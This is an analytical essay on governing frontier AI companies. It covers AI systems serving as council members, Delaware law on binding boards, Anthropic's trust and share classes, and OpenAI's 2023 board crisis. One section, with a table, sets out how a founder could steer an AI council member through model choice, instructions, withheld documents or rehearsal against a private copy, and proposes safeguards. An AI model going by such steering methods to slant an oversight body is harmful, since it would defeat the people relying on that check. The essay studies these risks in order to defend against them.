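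Kim and colleagues tested something closer to this kind of judgement by having 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, were again strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. People disagree about who suits a job, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable differences of opinion with the human raters.

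Forecasts matter too, because a decision about risk depends on what is likely to happen. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance of a yes.

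The gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks. Spiro measures an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, which may have used different questions. The models are also old (Spiro used GPT-4o, for example). Newer models are more accurate, but Kim and colleagues' findings about accuracy suggest that they are not necessarily more independent.

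Different models' policy judgements could be more or less alike than their factual ones. Developers train on much of the same text and reward similar behaviour, which might give their models similar values. But a developer can deliberately train a model on different principles, which is harder to do with facts. Nobody seems to have measured this for decisions like a council's. Researchers could start by giving several models the documents from a company's past decisions, with names and outcomes removed, to see where the models disagree and why.

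### Who controls the AI member?

Birchall reports a conversation between the head of Diligent, which makes board software, and a chief executive who had just heard about its new AI product. The executive said he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with AI, and asked to pay half of what they cost. "I want to make them nervous," he said. He was half joking, but a founder might like AI members for the same reason. An AI member receives only the information its operators give it, so it may be less able than a human member to notice that someone is manipulating it and complain.

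| What a founder might control | How it could shape the vote | Possible safeguard | Limit of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Try several and keep the most lenient | Let the human members choose | They may lack the skill to compare models |
| The instructions | Ask for proof of danger instead of proof of safety | Publish them | The founder can practise against them |
| The documents | Leave out a failed test | Send results straight from the testers | Nobody can request a document they have not heard of |
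| Updates | Switch to a version that objects less | Fix the version and require consent to change it | The model becomes outdated |
| The computers | Alter the input or the answer | Have an outside organisation run the model | Company secrets leave the building |

Small changes in wording can matter. One claim in the fact-checking study was that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, while the larger one found the evidence insufficient because its instructions required evidence for the whole claim. A founder who wrote a council member's instructions could choose how much proof the member needs before objecting.

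Pavlíček and colleagues also tested what happens when the important documents are missing, by replacing the evidence for all 300 claims with passages written about other claims. The smaller model still reached a verdict on 43 claims and the larger one on 21. Many of these verdicts were right, perhaps because the models had memorized the facts or because a passage happened to be relevant. But a council cannot rely on an AI member to detect every gap in its papers. In an earlier test with 100 claims, reordering the passages changed whether the result was correct for ten of them.

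Publishing the AI member's instructions and fixing its model version lets outsiders check it, but if the model is publicly available, the founder can also run a private copy and rewrite a proposal until the copy approves it. According to Birchall, some executives already do something similar with people, building digital replicas of colleagues to practise difficult boardroom discussions. A council could make such rehearsal harder by drawing the model at random from a list on the day of the vote, or by keeping part of the instructions secret until afterwards. Either measure would work less well if the models on the list tend to judge proposals the same way.

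Outside hosting makes confidential papers harder to protect. Samruk-Kazyna keeps SKAI's data on its own premises, which protects such papers but leaves the fund in control of the system. An auditor could host the model instead, under a duty of confidentiality, though someone other than the founder should hire and pay the auditor. A model that anyone can download is easier to keep unchanged, because its developer cannot withdraw it. If the founder's company trained the model, these measures are not enough, because the training itself may have biased the model toward the company.

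AI members have one advantage over human members, which is that an outside reviewer can rerun their votes if the host keeps the exact version of the model and a complete record of its inputs and outputs. If a hidden test result comes to light, the reviewer can add it to the documents and see whether the model changes its answer.

All this makes reviewing a more promising role for AI systems than voting, for now. Publishing an AI system's opinion does not require the law to treat the system as a person, and a manipulated opinion cannot approve a release by itself. Shared errors also do less damage when people weigh an argument than when they count seven copies of it as votes. The human members must still think for themselves. The recruiter who spoke to Birchall fears that directors who lean too heavily on AI will fall into a new kind of groupthink. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters on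 the website had absorbed the models' biases and found none, but the study was too small to rule out an effect, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. As a simple precaution, each member could write down a provisional vote before reading the AI's opinion.

### Consulting Claude

In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it will try to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect the model, explain its reasoning to Claude and develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement. It also says it has collected feedback on the document from Claude models.

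In November 2025 Anthropic promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about later models, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed preferences for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then drew up a standard process and published a support page.

Anthropic's promise to consult Claude on decisions that might affect it gives Claude a narrow advisory role, with no vote on whether to release a product or sign a contract. Anthropic also trains Claude on the constitution it asks Claude to comment on. The constitution acknowledges this problem and says that Anthropic does not treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the company has got things right.

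The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If a founder depended on Claude to carry out such a plan, Claude's refusal could obstruct it without a council vote. But Anthropic writes the constitution and controls the training, so it could train a later model without this instruction unless the change required someone else's consent.

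## How can a founder be legally bound to a council?

A founder who gives a council a veto may later ignore it or take it back. The law prevents this only if someone else can enforce the veto in court and the founder cannot cancel it alone. Both conditions depend on the kind of document that creates the veto. The rules also vary by place, and Delaware's matter most for American AI companies because many large companies are incorporated there.

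### Why directors cannot simply promise to obey

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board of directors in charge of a company's business, "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law or in the company's charter, its founding document. Directors must use their own judgement on behalf of the company and its shareholders. If they promised to follow an outside council's rulings, they would be handing decisions to people who might have no duty to the shareholders.

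*West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), a ruling from Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, describes the leading case, which dates from 1956. Six shareholders, who together could name eight directors, agreed that the eight would always vote as a bloc. If seven agreed on a decision, all eight had to support it, and otherwise an arbitrator would decide. The shareholders would remove any director who disobeyed. The court struck down the agreement because it took away the directors' duty to use their own best judgement. A council whose rulings bound the directors would be in much the same position as that arbitrator.

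Courts can also reject narrower promises. In an earlier case, directors let an appraiser set the terms of a share exchange within fixed limits, and the court held that the directors had to have the final say. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence that a newly elected board could not lift for six months, even though the defence restricted only one of the board's powers. A council may therefore be open to legal challenge even if it can only delay decisions.

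A company could instead promise to pay a penalty if it defied the council. Delaware courts usually accept contracts that make a decision expensive. They upheld one that promised a chief executive up to $20 million if the board interfered unreasonably with his work. But when another chief executive stood to receive as much as $1 billion if two directors were replaced, a court let a challenge proceed, because the cost might have left the board with no real choice. A penalty large enough to deter a rich AI company could be challenged for the same reason.

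Ordinary commercial contracts do not break the rule, even though they limit what a board can do later. A promise to a customer not to supply any model that fails an outside test would probably count as commercial, but a general promise to obey a council looks much more like a way of governing the company.

Boards have also used Section 141(a) to escape their promises. In one case, the four trustees of a nonprofit corporation had agreed who would succeed each of them. Three later voted to cancel the agreement and asked a court to confirm that it had never bound them, and the court did. A founder's directors could make the same argument about a promise to a council.

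A founder is freer to make promises as a shareholder than as a director. The judge in the trustees' case pointed out that shareholders own their shares and may sign away the rights that come with them. A founder could therefore promise the council never to vote their shares to abolish it, but could not promise how to vote as a director.

### Seven instruments compared

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
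|---|---|---|
| Board policy | Usually nobody outside the board | The directors, by majority vote |
| Charter clause | Shareholders, including the council if it owns a share | The directors and a majority of shareholder votes, unless the charter requires more |
| Special share class | Whoever holds the special shares | The same as for a charter clause, plus a majority of the special class if the change harms its rights |
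| Shareholder agreement | The company and the shareholders who signed it | The same parties, usually by unanimous agreement |
| Contract with an outside body | The company and that body | Both parties together, or one alone if the contract allows it |
| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust document names | Whoever the trust document names, by the vote it sets |
| Conditions agreed with a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, or a court |

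A board policy is the weakest of these, because the directors can usually repeal it at their next meeting. Investors have occasionally been able to sue over one. An Australian company that was moving its legal home to Delaware promised investors a vote before it extended any takeover defence beyond a year, then extended one without holding a vote. A judge allowed the investors' lawsuit to proceed, but the Delaware Supreme Court later rejected part of his reasoning.

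A charter clause avoids the problem with Section 141(a) because that section expressly allows the charter to limit the board. The main danger is repeal. A founder with 60% of the votes could remove an ordinary clause as soon as friendly directors proposed the change. If the charter required a 75% vote for repeal, the founder would need another 15% of all votes, or three-eighths of those held by everyone else. Delaware law would automatically require the same 75% vote to lower that threshold.

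A founder might still remove the clause by merging the company into a new one with a different charter. Delaware courts judge each legal method of making a change by its own rules. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, recounts that they barred one company from amending its charter to cancel dividends it owed to preferred shareholders, but let another cancel such dividends through a merger. A clause protecting a council should therefore cover mergers, sales of the company's assets and reincorporation in another state.

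A council's veto can be attached to a special class of shares, whose owner can then defend it in court. Venture capital firms often receive preferred shares that let them elect directors and block major decisions (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). A single "golden share" could carry the council's powers, much as Anthropic's trust elects directors through a special class of stock. But Laster doubts that a share can commit the board to particular actions, such as publishing the council's findings. Those commitments would have to go elsewhere in the charter or in a contract.

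A company can sign a shareholder agreement without a shareholder vote. The council should be a party to it, because if only the company and the founder sign, they can cancel it together.

A contract that makes an outside body's decisions binding raises the Section 141(a) problem most directly. It also needs a remedy other than damages, because a council loses no money when a company ignores its veto of a release, and a court might award it very little. The contract should let the council seek a court order stopping the release, and should provide money for lawyers. Ben & Jerry's independent board, which drew its powers from a merger agreement, had to go to court to defend them.

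A trust can hold a council's share or, as at Meta's Oversight Board, its money. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue trustees for neglecting their duties. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of beneficiaries, so its founding document has to name someone else to enforce it. Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's trust document lets the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough enforce the trust. The trust's purpose is to benefit humanity, but the document gives the public no right to enforce it.

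A company and its shareholders cannot cancel a regulator's conditions on their own. Regulators usually impose such conditions when a company needs official approval, as when attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. But the regulator decides whether to enforce them, and its priorities may change after an election.

A founder who wanted to be firmly bound could combine several legal instruments, so that the founder's lawyers would have to defeat all of them to undo the arrangement. The charter could create a golden share with a veto over protected decisions, a purpose trust could hold that share, and the founder could promise in a separate contract not to vote to abolish it.

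### The Moelis case

The most important recent dispute over these instruments involved a founder's power over his board. Ken Moelis started an investment bank in 2007 and took it public in April 2014. The day before trading began, he and the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written consent for eighteen kinds of decision. These included borrowing more than $20 million, appointing or removing senior officers, adopting the annual budget, paying dividends, settling important lawsuits and renaming the company. He could also choose candidates for a majority of the board's seats, and the board could not have more than eleven seats without his agreement.

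Moelis kept these rights as he sold his shares. By early 2024 his voting power had fallen from 96.8% to 40.4%, and he owned about 6.5% of the equity. A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued the company in March 2023, arguing that the agreement violated Section 141(a).

The company replied that every contract limits a board's freedom, so a court could not strike down this one without threatening ordinary business deals. Laster disagreed because the agreement was not part of any commercial deal, the only other parties were Moelis and entities he controlled, and the board could not end it. The company also argued that a veto left the directors free to make their own decisions. Laster answered that they were free only when Moelis agreed with them, like managers who must take every proposal to a board.

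In February 2024 Laster struck down all eighteen consent rights. He judged them as a group and did not decide whether a shorter list would have been valid. He also struck down the limit on the board's size, Moelis's right to fill vacancies left by his nominees, the board's duty to recommend those nominees to shareholders, and Moelis's right to seats on board committees. Moelis kept the right to choose candidates, to have the company nominate them, and to receive reasonable help in getting them elected. Laster added that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter or a golden share.

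Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature quickly passed a bill permitting them. The Senate approved it without dissent, the House approved it by 34 votes to 7, and the governor signed it in July 2024, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2024). The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* lets a company give current or prospective shareholders such rights by contract, without changing its charter. The law took effect on 1 August 2024 and covered existing agreements but not pending lawsuits, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old rules.

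On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The ruling depended on the difference between a void contract, which never has any legal force, and a voidable one, which remains valid until someone challenges it successfully. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains that the company could lawfully have put the same rights in its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable. The fund had three years to challenge the agreement's terms but waited almost nine.

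The court did not decide whether the consent rights had violated Section 141(a). Moelis regained them, as the company's law firm, Morris Nichols, announced in *Victory for Moelis in Governance Challenge* (2026). Shareholders may still challenge a particular use of them.

In June 2026, in a case about the insurance company Goosehead, Laster concluded that the Supreme Court's ruling had implicitly rejected the idea that some board powers are too central for even a charter to limit. If he is right, a charter could give a council a veto over important decisions such as the release of a model. But he expected the ruling's wider effect on Section 141(a) to be hard to predict, according to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive* (2026).

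### The same contract for a council or a founder

The 2024 law allows a company to sign a contract that requires the consent of "one or more persons or bodies", which could include an oversight council, before the company acts. The contract must be with a current or prospective shareholder, but the law sets no minimum holding, so a council could perhaps qualify by acquiring one share. A court might still ask whether the council had signed in its capacity as a shareholder, as the law requires.

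The contract cannot override the charter. A founder with enough votes might therefore defeat the council's veto by adding a conflicting clause to the charter, unless the contract also requires the council's consent to charter amendments.

Founders can use the same law to strengthen their own control. At Goosehead, a 2018 agreement gave the founders and other early owners a say over mergers, new lines of business and the hiring of senior officers as long as they held 10% of the shares. They kept these rights after selling enough shares to lose their voting majority. In September 2022 the company made the founders' 30-year-old son its chief financial officer, and its shares fell more than 21% in a day. A founder could similarly demand a veto over a council's budget or the appointment of its members.

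The effect of an exception to a veto also depends on who holds the veto. Goosehead settled a shareholder's lawsuit by letting its board act without the early owners' consent when the directors reasonably decided that their legal duties required it. The board normally has to give the owners notice and a hearing first, and the owners can challenge its decision in court. This exception gives the directors some protection from the founders, but if a council held the veto, the same exception could let directors chosen by the founder overrule the council.

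Another company, BRP Group, adopted a stricter exception after a shareholder sued. The Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* (2026) describes how BRP could bypass its early owners' veto if its independent directors decided unanimously, and in good faith, that doing so was best for the company and its shareholders. This exception would suit a council better, because a single independent director could keep the veto in force, but it would offer little protection if the founder had chosen all the independent directors.

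### Who can sue when a company neglects its purpose?

Many AI founders cite their company's status as a public benefit corporation as evidence of their commitment. The directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. But the people the company affects cannot sue to enforce this duty unless they also own enough shares.

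The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires the people suing to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would cost $10 billion. A listing would lower the requirement to $2 million, which a charity or a group of employees might afford.

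Suppose a public benefit corporation released a model that criminals used to attack hospitals. The hospitals and their patients could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's purpose. They might be able to sue for negligence, but only after the harm had happened. Shareholders who qualified to sue would find it hard to win, because the law generally protects directors who make an informed, disinterested and rational decision about how to balance competing interests. Those shareholders may also have profited from the decision.

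A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose. Under the Delaware Code, a founder can write a charter that requires these reports to be more frequent, public, or certified by a third party. A council could use the reports to check the company's claims.

### What AI laws require

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require companies to disclose how they manage risk, and do not make them set up a body that can overrule management. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, but lets them choose what that governance is. Illinois also requires independent audits, which can show that a company has broken its rules but do not give the auditor a vote on releases. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to assign responsibility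 for overseeing serious risks, for example to a board committee or an independent council, but does not require the overseer to have a veto.

Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Directors have more power than auditors, but such a law would do more to check founders if it also let someone other than the founders appoint some of the committee's members.

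## How do Anthropic's founders and its trust share power?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that holds a special share. Under the company's charter, this share lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders control the vote for the other three.

Anthropic created the special share in 2023, when it closed a funding round. Normally only shareholders can vote out a public benefit corporation's directors, but Anthropic wanted some of its directors to answer to people with no money at stake. It says it designed the trustees' arrangements to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, so that they could balance the public's interests with those of shareholders.

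Anthropic's trustees influence the company by choosing directors, advising it and approving or rejecting a narrow class of decisions under its safety policy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing for its share offering denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management.

### From one director to four

Morley and colleagues describe an original plan in which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven since February 2026.

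The trust has not always used this right. It filled its fourth seat in April 2026 with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left six directors, three elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The charter then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a founder, the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

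### The trustees

The trust has five seats, and one was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair and the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October. The vacancy dates from August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

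The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Yoshino and Lemos listed these short terms as a weakness, but a founder cannot directly refuse to renew a trustee. If the trustees also decide renewals by majority vote, the risk is instead that three of them could drop a fourth who kept disagreeing with them.

The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the Nasdaq stock exchange does not require this committee to be independent, because the trust controls most of the board seats and Anthropic therefore counts as a "controlled company". Anthropic used this exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, to the committee. The notice gives her no veto over new trustees, but it does give her time to argue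 against one.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic published the terms of its share offering on 26 October 2026. Trading began on 19 November, and the offering closed the next day. The final prospectus kept the main division of power from the October filing.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes four directors | No |
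| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

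The founders' 50.1% of the vote stays the same however many shares Anthropic sells, and they would keep it after their planned donations. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. For now, each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they have well over 50.1%.

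Most of the founders must agree before they can use the Class F share. If they don't, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal passes.

The Class F share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If exactly three remain, any two of them could direct a majority of the general vote. After the share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. The staggered terms would slow down a hostile buyer, but also any shareholders who wanted to replace poor directors.

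Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic but have no general vote. They and other suppliers still have influence through contracts, which set out when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Investors lost a seat on the board in the listing. Previously, holders of preferred shares elected one director and holders of common shares elected two. Shareholders now elect all three in a general vote, so the founders can choose all of them. The trust kept its four seats, and the power the founders gained came mainly from the investors.

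Class E is the hardest to assess. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to let employees cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls these issues "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the employees can decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trust, though many of them own shares and depend on the founders for promotion.

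### If the trust wants to remove the chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, even if they decide he is ignoring a serious risk, because the board selects and oversees the chief executive. They would first have to persuade the directors to act. If the directors they elected refused, the trustees could replace them with people more willing to do so.

The trustees would also have to agree with one another. If they choose directors by majority vote, as they choose new trustees, the four now serving could deadlock two to two.

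On a full board, the trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei by four votes to three, assuming that a simple majority is enough. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the outcome could depend on the board's rules about conflicts of interest. If Amodei were allowed to vote on his own dismissal, the vote could be tied at three to three, and the motion would fail. If the rules barred him from voting, it would pass by three votes to two.

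Dismissing Amodei would not remove him from the board, because the founders' votes fill his seat. He and his co-founders could use their other powers to fight the decision, perhaps with employees' support. Employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

Resigning in protest would be risky for the founders. If leaving Anthropic also means leaving their holding company, the Class F share would end 90 days after any five of them left. The trust would still elect four directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other three.

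### If the founders want to replace a director the trust elected

The founders' 50.1% does not help them remove one of the trust's directors, because the Class F share has no vote on those directors. Buying more Class A shares would not help either. The founders' simplest course is to persuade the trustees, who can remove the director at any time.

The founders may have more influence over one of the four seats. Zinner reports that the trust needs an additional approval to fill it. If the founders or people loyal to them give that approval, they could reject every candidate and leave the board split three to three. If the chief executive can still break ties, the founders would then control the board without electing a fourth director.

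A separate contract may also restrict the trust's choices. loops pointed out that the charter refers to a "Voting Agreement" that the trust has apparently signed. Anthropic had not published the agreement by early October, but loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

The founders could also turn to the employees. Mowshowitz concludes that the two groups can overrule the trust, but this does not settle whether they can remove a single director or only make larger changes. A power to remove individual directors would threaten the trust more, because the founders could get rid of one troublesome director without the publicity of abolishing the whole arrangement.

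### If shareholders want to end the trust

Changing the charter would be difficult without the trust's cooperation. In an ordinary Delaware company, the directors must propose an amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. The charter in force in October allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of share agreed.

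The other route is through the agreement that created the trust. Morley and colleagues describe "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust, or its powers, without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, on the theory that the company will have more experience by then and less need to correct the trust's design. The agreement was still private in early October, so loops could only presume that it let some large majority dissolve the trust.

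The threshold matters a lot now that the founders have half the votes. The table shows what they would need if the vote followed the same proportions as the general vote. It leaves out their Class A shares, which would make each target easier to reach.

| Share of all votes needed to end the trust | Share of Class A votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | None |
| Two-thirds | 33% |
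| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% |

If ending the trust required a simple majority, the founders could do it alone. If the threshold were 85%, holders of a little over 30% of the Class A shares could block it. Shareholders other than the founders could not end the trust on their own at any of these thresholds, because they have less than half the votes. These figures do not apply if the agreement counts votes differently, for instance by leaving out the Class F share.

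KSL reports that Anthropic's filing provides for the trust's share passing to someone who is not bound by the company's mission. If that happened, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But the new holder could choose most of the directors, who have wide freedom in balancing public benefit against profit.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust's most visible work is appointing directors. Besides Kreps and Narasimhan, it elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and probably Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust did. Narasimhan and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee, so directors from the trust's side of the board see the company's risks most closely. This improves on the policy that Stelling and colleagues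 scored, under which Anthropic had no such committee.

The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees cannot directly veto either, but the notice lets them ask their directors to intervene. The notice would be of little use if it arrived after the directors had voted, or while the trustees were still looking for someone to fill an empty seat.

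The trust's advice is harder to judge. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and Kahn writes that the trustees advise its leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. Neither gives an example of a release that the advice stopped or changed. The trustees may have prevented bad decisions in private, or the company may have listened and then done as it planned. An override record would help outsiders tell which happened.

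The trust's role in releasing models is also unclear. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who would have the final say over a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, replied that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's safety policy leaves most of these decisions to executives, and replacing the directors who supervise them would probably take too long to stop an imminent release.

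### Criticisms of the trust

Early critics doubted that the trust had any real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under rules the company had not published, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The 2026 filing partly addresses this by setting out who elects which directors. But loops argues that a company with Anthropic's stated purpose should also publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, which could show how easily someone might take away the trust's powers.

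A second group of criticisms concerns the trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He pointed out that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could help preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Since each group of trustees chooses the next, the founders' influence could last long after the first trustees have left.

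Cuéllar's move to an executive job raises a related concern. Trustees who know that the company may hire them have a reason to stay on good terms with its founders, even if they own none of its shares. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee, but the trust could reduce this temptation by barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a year or two after they leave.

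Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The present trustees made their names in global health, national security, economics and physics, which fits his view. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024, and is now on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Trustees can choose good directors without knowing how to test a model, but they also have to approve some risk reports, and for that they would need either more technical knowledge or expert advisers of their own.

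The vacancies are the easiest problem to fix. Anthropic's trustees left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months and may still not have filled it, and while it was empty a founder could break ties on the board. A deadline for filling seats would help, as would a rule letting one of the trust's remaining directors cast the absent member's vote until the trustees name a replacement.

### Anthropic's case for sharing power

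In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their votes protect the company from investors who want faster profits and from a hostile buyer who might misuse its technology. The trust is meant to keep the company to its purpose if the founders fail to. The trustees could replace directors who stopped taking safety seriously, and the founders could resist trustees who were careless or had their own agenda.

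This is a reasonable answer to the question of who oversees a powerful council, which Schuett and colleagues left open. Trustees with no financial stake lose no money if they ruin the company, and without an outside check a bad group could stay in place indefinitely. Whether the founders should provide that check is less clear, since the trust is supposed to restrain them.

### Does a kill switch make trustees prudent?

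A mission guardian is a person or body that can put a company's stated mission above its investors' wishes. A kill switch, such as the failsafe provisions in Anthropic's trust agreement, lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians.

The argument for a kill switch is that trustees who know shareholders can remove them have a reason to avoid needless damage, explain their decisions and save their power for serious cases. Guardians whom nobody can remove may lack that reason. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of Ben & Jerry's "could do whatever they wanted", no matter how much it hurt the parent company, Unilever. The high threshold for removal is meant to protect trustees in ordinary disagreements. Investors may also be more willing to fund a company with a trust if they can remove trustees who behave recklessly.

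The kill switch could also make trustees too cautious about opposing shareholders. Suppose the trustees want to stop a release that would earn billions of dollars but has a small chance of causing a disaster. Stopping it would deprive shareholders of those earnings, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who own no shares. A large majority of shareholders might then vote to end the trust even if the trustees were right. A high voting threshold makes this less likely, but it also protects reckless trustees.

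The founders' new voting power makes this problem worse because it gives the trustees more reason to be cautious with the founders than with anyone else. If the Class F share counts towards the threshold, investors can never use the kill switch without the founders, so trustees who anger investors are safe as long as they keep the founders' support. The founders already have half the votes, so to use the kill switch against trustees who challenge them, they need only persuade enough of the other shareholders, many of whom may also prefer the more profitable course.

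Anthropic could correct this by excluding all the founders' votes when shareholders decide whether to end the trust. The trustees would then need the support of a reasonable share of outside investors, who could still end the trust for protecting the public at their expense. Requiring two votes several months apart would at least give the trustees time to publish their reasons and regulators time to read them.

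## What happened when councils defied those they were meant to check?

Anthropic's trustees have never openly fought the company's founders, so the best evidence on how such a fight might go comes from two other companies. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive in 2023. Ben & Jerry's independent directors tried in 2021 to end the company's sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Both boards had strong formal powers, but in each case their opponents got their way before any court ruled.

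### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it needed far more money, so it moved its staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the nonprofit's directors had complete control of the subsidiary, chose their own successors and had no duty to make a profit. Investors received a written warning that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the subsidiary, but had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

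In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside.

| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 | The board dismisses Altman and names Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
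| 19 | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new AI team there. |
| 20 | About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returns and the board resigns. Murati and Sutskever both sign the letter. |
| 22 | The board agrees to take Altman back. Every director except D'Angelo is to step down. |

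The directors could appoint a new chief executive but could not make the staff work for him. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible, because they could go together and continue much the same work. Employees also owned part of the subsidiary, which would have been worth little without them. Other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also campaigned for Altman's return.

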